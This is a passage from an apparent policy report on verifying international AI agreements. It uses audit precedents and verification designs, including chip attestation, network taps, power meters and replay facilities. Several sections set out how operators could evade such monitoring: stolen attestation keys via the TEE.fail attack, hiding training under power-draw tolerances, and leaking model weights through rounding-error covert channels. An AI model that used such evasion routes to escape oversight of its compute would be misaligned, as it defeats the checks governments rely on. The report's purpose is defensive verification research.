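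Nobody has shown that Microsoft's or Amazon's auditors falsify anything, and a global accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small testing company in Surat. But the experiment suggests that rules against cheating aren't enough when a client can switch auditors.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and an audit in Johor would be harder. In Gujarat, an engineer could repeat a pollution reading ten days later because the factory was still running. Nobody can repeat a reading of a training run that has ended, so a second auditor would need records that the company couldn't have altered since. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, while few firms have the skills to audit a hyperscaler.

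Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings, so auditors there mainly needed protection from clients' financial influence. Random assignment and central pay provide that protection, but they don't help if a government can give orders to every auditor in the pool.

The researchers tested all the changes as a package, so they can't say which one had the largest effect. They argue that each change depends on the others. For example, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. A government that copied only the cheapest change might therefore get little benefit.

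### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, already audits a sensitive industry across borders. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The evidence starts with the company or agency that runs a plant. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material and records of how they run the plant. Governments use such records to declare their stocks to the IAEA, and must report changes within 30 days of the end of the month, as Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain. Inspectors then visit the plant, compare the records with the material, and check the seals and cameras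 they left there. As under New START, a false declaration is a breach by the state.

Iraq showed that accounts can look honest and still mislead. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA's standard agreements require it to verify the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declarations (IAEA 2013). Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, in some cases with two hours' notice.

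An AI version of nuclear safeguards would have Microsoft keep records of chip use, the US government declare the totals, and inspectors check them in Johor. Chips are easier to count than uranium dissolved in acid, but counting them proves less. Inspectors who find all the declared plutonium in its vault in December know that none of it is in a bomb, but finding all 10,000 chips in their racks wouldn't show what the chips had computed in March.

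The nuclear model also has an exception that Washington would probably want to copy. The United States voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear sites, but it can exclude any with direct national security significance. The same exception in an AI agreement would let the Pentagon keep inspectors away from the kind of training run that worries China most.

### The Huawei center in Banbury

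Britain has faced a problem much like China's, because its phone companies wanted to use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese supplier that the British government didn't fully trust. In November 2010, Huawei opened a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in the products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the center, employed its staff and agreed its budget.

A parliamentary committee argued in 2013 that the staff of Huawei's evaluation center in Britain should work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, recommended that they stay Huawei employees, because outsiders would have had less access to the company's code and engineers. For instance, Huawei had secrecy agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The staff stayed at Huawei, but GCHQ took the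 lead in senior appointments and chaired a new oversight board. The staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the center's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance". By the time of its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the center had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year. Huawei's software build process was also so disorderly that the center's staff couldn't confirm that the source code they examined was the code running in British networks. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to the Chinese state.

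Huawei paid for an examination that repeatedly embarrassed it. The British state probably made this possible by controlling the senior appointments, the choice of products and the reports to ministers. But the Oversight Board complained in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) that a contractual matter had restricted which products British officials could choose for testing. Ernst & Young's yearly check also excluded the center's technical ability and whether the whole arrangement made sense.

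US sanctions on Huawei then reduced the productivity of the Banbury center, and in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a new company that wasn't on the US trade blacklist. After the United States tightened its chip rules that year, British officials doubted they could still vouch for some future products. The British government now requires phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). It has since ended the oversight committee, as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports.

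### Oracle as TikTok's reviewer

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered the US government a similar arrangement, in which Oracle, an American company, would store Americans' data and inspect TikTok's source code. Officials negotiated for more than two years and then rejected the offer. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale. The federal appeals court that upheld the law described the officials' reasons for rejecting the offer (D.C. Circuit, 2024).

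US officials doubted that Oracle could review TikTok's code adequately, despite its "considerable resources". Even if Oracle could verify every line, they thought Beijing could exert influence through TikTok's commercial features, which a code review wouldn't reveal. They concluded that the deal would have relied on "trusting ByteDance". The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok. The judges deferred to the officials without deciding whether Oracle's review would have worked.

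Chinese officials could make almost the same argument about Microsoft. The US government can hardly expect them to rely on an American reviewer of Microsoft if it wouldn't rely on an American reviewer of a Chinese company.

In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's US business, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 percent. Oracle holds 15 percent, according to Cloudwards' *ByteDance Announces U.S. TikTok Deal; Creation of American TikTok Joint Venture*. Under the terms in the venture's announcement, published by the investor Silver Lake, the venture is responsible for reviewing the source code, with Oracle's help. Oracle therefore owns part of the company whose code it helps review, and it also hosts that company's systems.

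Four months after the deal closed, Senator Markey (2026) complained in a letter to Oracle that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. He still couldn't find out what Oracle did as the reviewer, and he asked whether its employees would review any code themselves and whether a review could catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch.

### Eight requirements

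These cases suggest what an auditor would need in order to convince Brazil, Malaysia and perhaps China.

1. **Independent appointment and pay.** If the company or Washington controls these, it can replace an unwelcome auditor or starve it of money. Companies could pay a fee per chip into a fund, and a body representing the agreement's members could assign auditors at random. The fund should hold several years' money. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 after the organization admitted Palestine, and UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget.

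2. **Agreed nationalities.** Any auditor's home government might put pressure on them, but it would struggle to silence a whole mixed team. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state object to individual inspectors. An AI agreement should limit the number of objections, because Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

3. **A legal seat and immunities beyond the reach of US orders.** An American court can demand files from an accounting firm with an office in New York, and may forbid the firm to mention it. A treaty body in Geneva would be much harder to reach. Immunity from lawsuits wouldn't stop sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, so the auditor should also avoid depending on American email, cloud storage or banks.

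4. **Access to raw logs, sites and staff.** A company's summary can mislead without containing a false sentence, as Microsoft's description of its digital escorts did. Auditors should compare the original billing, power and job-scheduling records and walk through every hall. They should also interview engineers, salespeople and electricians separately, with no manager or company lawyer in the room. A salesperson might mention a customer who is missing from the engineers' records.

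5. **Unannounced visits.** With enough warning, a company can pause or disguise a job. If a prohibited run lasts 60 days and auditors visit on six random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is 1 − (305/365)⁶, or about 66 percent. Twelve visits would raise it to 88 percent, though the auditors would still have to recognize the run.

6. **Protected whistleblowers.** The people who know about a violation may otherwise stay silent or complain only to their employer, as one of the Pentagon escorts did for years. They need a confidential way to reach the auditor, and protection from dismissal and prosecution. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, suggest paying bounties to people who reveal computing missing from a company's accounts. Malaysia could protect workers in Johor, but only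 Congress could protect an American engineer who revealed a classified job.

7. **A right to report obstruction.** Readers might otherwise mistake an incomplete audit for a clean one. The auditor should be free to publish that the company kept it out of a hall, even if it can't say why, and nobody else should edit the report. In 1993 the IAEA announced that it couldn't verify North Korea's declaration after the country refused access to two sites.

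8. **Secrecy rules that protect customers.** Tenants would resist an audit that exposed their business to competitors, and Chinese tenants would worry about their names reaching BIS. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, inspectors receive only the "minimum necessary" information about a plant and can read especially sensitive designs on site instead of taking copies. An AI agreement should also forbid governments to use audit findings to enforce export controls.

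An auditor's need for access can conflict with its independence. Britain left the Banbury staff on Huawei's payroll because insiders could see more. A compromise for Johor might be for independent auditors to choose the records and watch company engineers retrieve them.

### How much assurance an audit could give

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI developers into four levels, according to how much an auditor takes on trust:

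| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one AI system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Spend months checking internal records and interviewing staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Monitor the whole company for years, with someone else paying | Collusion among several parties, or tampering with the hardware or monitoring system |
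| 4 | Check continuously for deception, using several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice in AI. They didn't think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet, but suggested that with prompt investment they might be ready by early and late 2027 respectively. Their very uncertain cost estimates run from $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

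The levels would need some adapting for cloud companies, but level 3 comes close to what Brazil wants. The proposal's example of a level 3 finding is that a company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed threshold. China would probably need level 4, because it would suspect an American cloud company, an American chipmaker and the US government of colluding, which a level 3 audit could miss.

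A cloud company's SOC 2 audit is hard to place on this scale because it covers only security controls. It gives less assurance than level 1 about whether prohibited training took place in Johor.

A compliance report also fails most of the eight requirements, even when it comes from one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The company hires and pays the firm, whose American partners must obey American courts. The auditors see some original records, interview staff, keep customers' information confidential, and can qualify their opinion if the company restricts their work. But they normally arrange visits in advance and cannot offer a whistleblower a bounty or legal protection.

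Hiring the same firm's Malaysian partnership would help only a little, because although the Big Four are networks of separate national partnerships, their members share a brand and often the same global clients. In 2023, Chinese officials reportedly urged state-owned companies to stop using the Big Four over data security concerns.

### Objections to outside inspectors

Cloud companies would object that auditors might learn their trade secrets or their customers'. Operators of nuclear plants have the same worry. Fischer and colleagues describe a "black-box" arrangement in which inspectors normally stay out of a commercially sensitive part of a plant, and the operator accounts separately for the material there. In Johor, auditors could similarly check a limit on the size of training runs by measuring a customer's chips, electricity and network traffic, without opening its files.

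Some tests can protect both the auditor's and the company's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one of Google's Gemini models inside protected hardware, which hid the researchers' questions from Google and the model's weights from the researchers. The method works only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude. In this test both were US companies, Google and Nvidia, so a Chinese official might not accept the result.

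An auditor would also need the consent of the country it works in. Malaysia can admit auditors to Johor and make access a condition of running a data center there. But many of the records may be at the company's headquarters, and the US government could object to releasing them. China refused for years to let American regulators inspect the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. It agreed in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. Malaysia alone doesn't have that kind of leverage over Microsoft, but a group of host countries might have more.

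US export controls could hinder an audit that all the parties had agreed to. Showing controlled technical information to a foreigner can count as an export even if nothing is shipped. Customer names, chip-hours and electricity bills probably aren't controlled, but detailed network designs or a chip's internal software might be. BIS already has a license exception for certain items that exporters send to the IAEA for nuclear safeguards, and it could write a similar one for AI auditors. Until it did, officials could stall an audit by delaying a license, so the auditor should be free to report the delay.

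The fear that inspectors will spy has some basis. In 1999, journalists revealed that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. An American cloud company could reasonably worry that a Chinese inspector would look for ways to hack its data center.

Inspectors could work in mixed pairs, leave their own devices outside, use equipment that both sides had examined, and take away only answers to agreed questions. China could also nominate people from a third country that it trusts. Some risk would remain, because anyone who walks through a site learns something about it. The United States and Russia accepted that risk at nuclear weapons bases.

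### Adding the requirements in Malaysia

Suppose Malaysia starts with the American operator's SOC 2 opinion on the Johor data center and adds the eight requirements one at a time:

| Requirement added | What Malaysia gains | What China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment and pay | An auditor with less reason to please the operator | Little, while US orders can still reach the auditor |
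| Agreed nationalities | Malaysian experts who learn how to check such sites | A team member it trusts, who could refuse to sign |
| Seat and immunities outside US reach | Protection if Washington dislikes a finding | Some evidence about runs that Washington approved |
| Raw logs, sites and staff | A way to compare chip permits with the chips in the racks | Details to compare with its own intelligence |
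| Unannounced visits | A deterrent to careless or dishonest tenants | Less chance that the operator hides a job before a visit |
| Protected whistleblowers | Tips from local staff | A small chance of hearing about a classified job |
| Right to report obstruction | Grounds for suspending the operator's permit | A warning even when secrecy law keeps auditors out |
| Secrecy rules | Customers who are willing to stay | Some protection for Chinese tenants |

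Malaysia would get most of its benefit from an ordinary good audit, while China would depend much more on keeping the auditor outside US control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Malaysian officials think there is an 80 percent chance that nobody is breaking the agreement in Johor, an 18 percent chance that a company is cheating on its own, and a 2 percent chance that Washington has approved a secret run. Chinese officials put these chances at 20, 20 and 60 percent.

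Suppose an audit firm subject to US orders catches 90 percent of ordinary cheating but only 10 percent of runs that Washington approved. A clean audit would raise Malaysia's confidence from 80 to about 96 percent, but China's only from 20 to 26 percent. If an auditor outside US control caught half of the approved runs and just as much ordinary cheating, a clean audit would raise Malaysia's confidence to about 97 percent and China's to 38 percent. China's confidence would reach 71 percent only if the auditor also caught 90 percent of the approved runs.

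Cost is probably not the main obstacle. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 10,000 fully rented chips would earn about $219 million a year. A $5 million audit would cost a little over 2 percent of that.

Malaysia could impose several of the requirements under its own law, including random assignment of auditors, surprise visits and protection for local whistleblowers. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it might lose investment or its supply of American chips if auditors found a violation. Brazil would therefore want a say in choosing the auditors, and Washington would want the same team to inspect Alibaba's data centers in Malaysia.

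Foreign auditors would need American consent to inspect data centers in the United States, which would probably demand an exemption for national security sites, like the one it has from international nuclear inspections. Whether they worked there or in their own country, the auditors would be reading logs from the cloud company's own equipment, which the company could program to record false information.

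## Physical and cryptographic evidence that does not rest on the company's word

Verification researchers want to reduce reliance on those logs. They argue that Brazil wouldn't have to trust a company's report if the company had already committed to evidence that others could check, such as a fingerprint of all the data that left the building or readings from a power meter that Brazil had installed. The company would still write the report, but its claims would have to match evidence it could no longer change.

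Physical and cryptographic evidence would expose a false report whether the company lied for money or on Washington's orders, so it is probably the best answer to China's doubts. But much of the equipment it requires has only been proposed, and none of it can detect an undeclared data center.

### Three things to check and six ways to check them

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from what a company has declared, meaning what it has reported about its own computing. The verifier, the party that checks, then has three jobs:

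- Check the declared uses. Did the company run the jobs it listed, and did the models, data and code meet the rules?
- Look for undeclared uses in known data centers. Do the listed jobs account for everything the chips did?
- Look for hidden data centers, including scattered groups of chips that could work together.

If the company reports 39 large jobs in Johor, the verifier has to confirm that those jobs were what the company said they were and that no other large jobs ran there. It also has to confirm that nobody trained a prohibited model at a site that isn't on any list.

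Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked only at large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it could show | Does it need the company's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which software each chip ran | Yes, to switch them on and perhaps to replace older chips |
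| Network taps | Whether the data traffic fits the declared jobs | Yes, to install them and to supply data later |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Yes, to install them and to let others rerun jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | No, though a company could intimidate its staff |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Usually, to make the staff available |
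| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | No |

They think any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully, but they expect cheats to find ways around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner, with the legal protections that outside auditors would need.

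A layer of verification that needs the company's cooperation can still be useful against a dishonest company, because Brazil would notice if the company refused to let anyone install a meter, whereas it can't see a lie in a report.

### What a chip's signature proves

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains what hardware attestation on AMD's server processors relies on. A security processor inside the chip signs the software's fingerprint with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets during manufacturing. The certificates that authenticate that key trace back to a root key that AMD holds.

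The same hardware supports confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version for AI servers. The main processor and the Nvidia AI chip each sign a report, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after both reports pass a check. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called the lack of support for several linked chips the main limitation. The Blackwell system partly removes that limitation by encrypting the links between the AI chips in a server, but a large training run needs thousands of chips.

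A signature identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Asad and colleagues point out that the chip will correctly fingerprint software that contains a backdoor. Brazil would get more from the signature if both sides had read the program's source code beforehand and agreed that it counted training operations correctly. Brazil would also need a list of every chip, because a company could run the approved program on 8,000 chips and something else on another 2,000.

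AI companies are unlikely to let a foreign government read their training code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) suggests running automated tests on secret code inside protected hardware, which would sign the results together with the code's fingerprint. The verifier would learn the results but not the code. Imamura has built a prototype that checks short programs for security flaws. A developer could run many tests and show only the good results, so Brazil would have to specify the tests in advance.

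Beijing would have a more basic objection, which is that AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American and each holds the keys that certify its own chips. A manufacturer could certify a key that belonged to no real chip and give it to an intelligence agency. Anyone holding that key could then use ordinary software to sign reports that an approved program was running, whatever the real chips were doing. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system fails if a manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

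There is no public evidence that any of the three has done this. But Beijing didn't rely on Nvidia's assurances about the H20, and American officials would be at least as suspicious of a key that Huawei held. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

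### The TEE.fail attack

Attackers can also steal a chip's keys without the manufacturer's help. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected part of a chip, known as the "trusted execution environment". The attacker places a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard, watches the encrypted data going past, and uses patterns in it to recover the signing keys. The equipment costs less than $1,000. With stolen keys, the researchers ran AI jobs outside the protected hardware and still passed Nvidia's check.

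*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers, but that the attacker also has to control the server's operating system. Intel (2025) replied that it still does not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

Intel's position makes sense for a bank that rents servers and worries about remote hackers. But in Johor, the cloud company owns the building, can open the servers and controls much of their software. If it wanted to forge evidence for Brazil, it would already have the access the attack requires.

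Some recent research deals with physical attacks by relying on the cloud company. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the chip's signature with one from a provider-certified security module in the same server. An outsider can then tell that a job ran in the provider's data center and not on a machine in an attacker's workshop. They built a version on Google Cloud. They treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

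Imamura likewise calls cloud providers "natural candidates" to host the automated tests, provided they have no reason to favor either side. These assumptions are sensible when a customer distrusts a software developer and the cloud company has no stake in the dispute. But Brazil doubts the cloud company itself, and neither design protects Brazil if that company attacks its own servers. The companies also make the same argument from reputation for their own reports.

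Research on confidential computing leaves a problem unsolved, because someone other than the cloud company would have to guard the servers. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves the building

Network taps avoid the problem of the manufacturer's key by recording what goes in and out of a data center instead of asking its chips what they did. The most detailed design comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. With the later checks that Cankaya describes in the working paper, it would work like this:

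1. The company seals off a group of AI servers so that data can enter and leave only through cables with a tap.
2. The tap overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message. It also sends the packets on at fixed times, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. The tap computes a hash of the contents, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically work backwards to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrives.
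4. The company keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Weeks or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The company must put the matching data into a secure facility, where computers confirm the hashes and run those parts of the job again.
6. The facility tells the verifier whether each sample passed, and nothing else.

The company fails the check if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match the hash. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the company may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

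Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing cable, made of fused glass fibers, gives the company a copy of everything the processor sends. The company computes the same hashes and checks that the processor sends nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, which is far easier than proving that a modern chip contains no hidden circuits.

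Some parts of a data packet have to be random to keep the connection secure, and whoever chose them could hide a message there. The tap therefore sets them with a digital coin flip. Each side locks in a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the tap combines them. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't control the result.

A Chinese-made tap could in principle be installed on an American company's cables in Johor. The company would probably object strongly, but it could check every bit the tap sent out.

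The tap sits at the edge of the sealed area and doesn't record a training run inside, which is an important limitation for an agreement about training. It is meant to stop the company from secretly getting the results out. If the company trained a forbidden model and then served it to users through the same cables, a rerun using the declared models wouldn't reproduce the forbidden model's answers. To observe training directly, engineers would have to tap the much faster links between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to later work.

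The company could also smuggle a model out a little at a time. AI chips may add up numbers in a different order each time, so rounding errors can make two honest runs give slightly different answers. A verifier who tolerates those differences leaves room for hidden messages, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about 0.1 bit per token. At that rate, a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. By the same arithmetic, the 10,000 chips in Johor would take about 46 days.

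Engineers could mostly close this gap by making reruns exact. The company would have to record details such as the software versions, the way it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has shown that this works for a model with 4 billion weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that makes a much larger model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Doing the same for every job in a commercial data center would be much harder, because a single library or update that behaves unpredictably can make a rerun's results differ from the original's.

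### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't have to rerun everything. The formula for China's chance of catching a falsified list also works here, with *p* as the share of records that the company has misreported and *k* as the number that the verifier checks at random. Suppose one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges:

$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-(1-0.001)^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

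So the verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching the company. That chance is practically the same whether the company holds ten million records or ten billion, so large sites don't require many more challenges. With only 100 challenges, the chance would be about 10 percent.

The verifier also has to decide what counts as a record. A 60-day training run on every chip in Johor would use 16 percent of the year's computing time. If the verifier checked what a given chip was doing at 20 random moments, it would have about a 97 percent chance of catching the run at least once. But training sends little data outside, so the same run might account for far less than 0.1 percent of the traffic records. Sampling chip-hours would therefore work much better than sampling data packets, although the company would then have to keep evidence of what happened inside the sealed area.

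None of this helps if the company never logged the job. Suppose it trained the forbidden model on servers without a tap. Every record available to the verifier could then be true, which makes *p* zero, and the chance of detection is

$$1-(1-0)^k = 0$$

The verifier could issue a million challenges without finding the missing job. To notice it, the verifier would need a count of the chips and some measure of total computing.

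Technical failures could also cause false alarms. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed this way, 3,200 challenges would have about a 27 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise China might treat a software bug as a violation, or an American company might explain away a real violation as a technical failure.

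### Checking the total against the power bill

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to work out from its own power meter whether the jobs the company declared account for everything the chips did. The company's software couldn't alter the meter's readings.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a company could do without its energy reading looking suspicious. The amount depends on how much the energy used per operation can vary. Suppose a company declares 100 units of computing, and an honest company might use anything from 1 to 1.4 kilowatt-hours per unit. The company runs the declared work as efficiently as possible and uses 100 kilowatt-hours. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 140, so the company can use the other 40 for hidden work. If that work takes 0.8 kilowatt-hours per unit, the company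 can hide 50 units, half as much as it declared.

In general, the energy limit on hidden work is

$$\frac{(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})\,D+S}{h}$$

where *D* is the declared work and the two *r* values are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs per unit. *S* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *h* is the lowest cost per unit of hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

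Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. They also found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. With the tightest extra restrictions, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

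The 10,000 H100s in Johor could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the same 5.9 percent applied there, the company could hide up to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the EU threshold. The real figure may well be lower, since the calculation assumes the best conditions for cheating, but a power meter can't enforce that threshold by itself. The meter works better alongside replay, because rerunning a declared job shows how much energy it should have used.

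A verifier can also look at the pattern of power use instead of the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a detector that flags anything unlike the declared work. During a day of testing on one H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training that the researcher had hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

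The detector depends on a clean recording of the declared work, which the verifier has to make on the company's chips. When the researcher added the equivalent of 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training. There was no sign of a fault, and the detector still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Verifiers would have to control the chips while making the recording, perhaps by loading the software themselves.

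Another check could remove hidden jobs from a server. The verifier fills the server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. If the memory is full, it has no room for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for a group of servers' working memory and hours for their disks. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun early experiments.

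### Where to rerun the jobs

The replay facility is probably the hardest part to agree on. It has to handle an AI company's model weights, training data and customers' requests, and a rival government has to trust its results. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) called mutually trusted computing for this purpose "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a jointly verified data center in one of its main proposals.

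Cankaya proposes building three small clusters in one guarded room. The company's side would trust one, the verifier's side another, and a third party the last. Each cluster would have different hardware and software. All three would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless all three clusters produced it. The facility might fit into three server racks.

China's cluster would still need fast AI chips, and it might have to use American ones. Cankaya suggests putting a very simple Chinese-made computer in charge of them. This computer would give the chips a job's inputs but not the result the company claimed, then compare the two results itself. A rigged chip couldn't fake a match without the expected answer. Washington would probably have to license any American chips, since a Chinese government team would be using them.

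The facility could stand in several places:

| Location | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the Johor data center | Model weights and customer data never leave the site | Foreign equipment handles secrets in the company's own building, and every site needs its own facility |
| Elsewhere in Malaysia | One facility could serve both American and Chinese operators | Companies have to move their secrets, and Malaysia wants to keep both as investors |
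| A treaty body's building in a neutral state such as Switzerland | No operator or host of data centers controls the building | The data crosses borders, so export controls and privacy laws may apply |

The Johor site looks best for a first facility, because an American company would probably refuse to send its model weights anywhere that Chinese officials could visit. Guards from several countries would have to watch the room. Security there would also have to be stricter than in the rest of the data center, since even a few leaked bits might matter if they belonged to an encryption key.

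Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the room unnecessary. They let a company prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips about one day. That is feasible, but leading models are much larger, and the proofs use slightly different arithmetic from AI chips, so the results may not match exactly. Proving that a declared job ran also doesn't rule out undeclared jobs.

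### Data centers that nobody declared

Even if the tap, the meter and the replay facility all worked perfectly in Johor, Brazil would know only that no prohibited training had taken place there. The American company could still have trained the model at an unlisted site in Texas. Cankaya and colleagues say their design doesn't address undeclared computing.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory, follow them to declared data centers, and check with visits and cameras that they stayed there. Buildings are harder to find, and a developer might spread a training run across many small ones. Chips could also report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world, but someone who stole a chip's key could fake its location.

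Small errors in the count would matter. If an agreement covered 5 million chips and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, 50,000 would be missing, enough to fill five data centers like the one in Johor.

China would find it especially hard to count American chips, because Nvidia and the US government hold the sales records. Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan admitting inspectors from Beijing. South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory that AI chips need, so their sales figures could provide a separate estimate. Beyond that, China would have to rely on its satellites and spies, as it does now.

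### What exists and what a pilot could test

The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed messages from AI chips | On sale, but attackers with physical access have broken them |
| Ordinary network taps | In wide use; Frankfurt's stock exchange has used 60 devices to monitor its network |
| A tap that rival governments could share | A design and a slow software simulation |
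| Exact replay | Works for some models, but nobody has shown it for every job in a large data center |
| Power checks | Laboratory measurements on a few chips |
| A replay facility for rival governments | A design |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of AI jobs | Work for medium-sized models, slowly |

Very few people are working on the missing parts. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended a Berkeley workshop on verifying AI treaties. Participants thought mainland China had essentially no community working on the subject. Beijing is unlikely to accept equipment that its own engineers haven't tried to break.

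There is a small precedent for cooperation between organizations that keep secrets from each other. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data. All three had good reasons to cooperate, so the demonstration wasn't much of a test against cheating.

A better pilot would assume that the operator was cheating. Cankaya and colleagues think a useful demonstration needs only one AI server, one tap and one verification server, and would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Malaysia could host two such setups, one on an American company's server and one on Alibaba's. American, Chinese and Malaysian engineers would each supply one of the replay clusters, and Brazil could run the test.

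Each week for 40 weeks, Brazil would secretly toss a coin to decide whether the operator should behave honestly or try to hide a training run. The operator would control all the software on its server and earn a bonus for every run that went undetected. At the end of each week, the verifiers would say whether they thought the operator had cheated. If they guessed, they would get about 20 weeks right and have about a 2 percent chance of getting 27 or more. A real agreement would need a much better score than 27, with very few false accusations in the honest weeks. The verifiers should also judge each week separately from ordinary billing and usage records, to show whether the new equipment was worth its cost.

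The operator would also need protection from the verifiers. To test that protection, Brazil could put a secret number on each server and offer the verifiers a bonus for extracting it through the tap or the replay facility. If they succeeded, AI companies should not allow the equipment to be used with their models.

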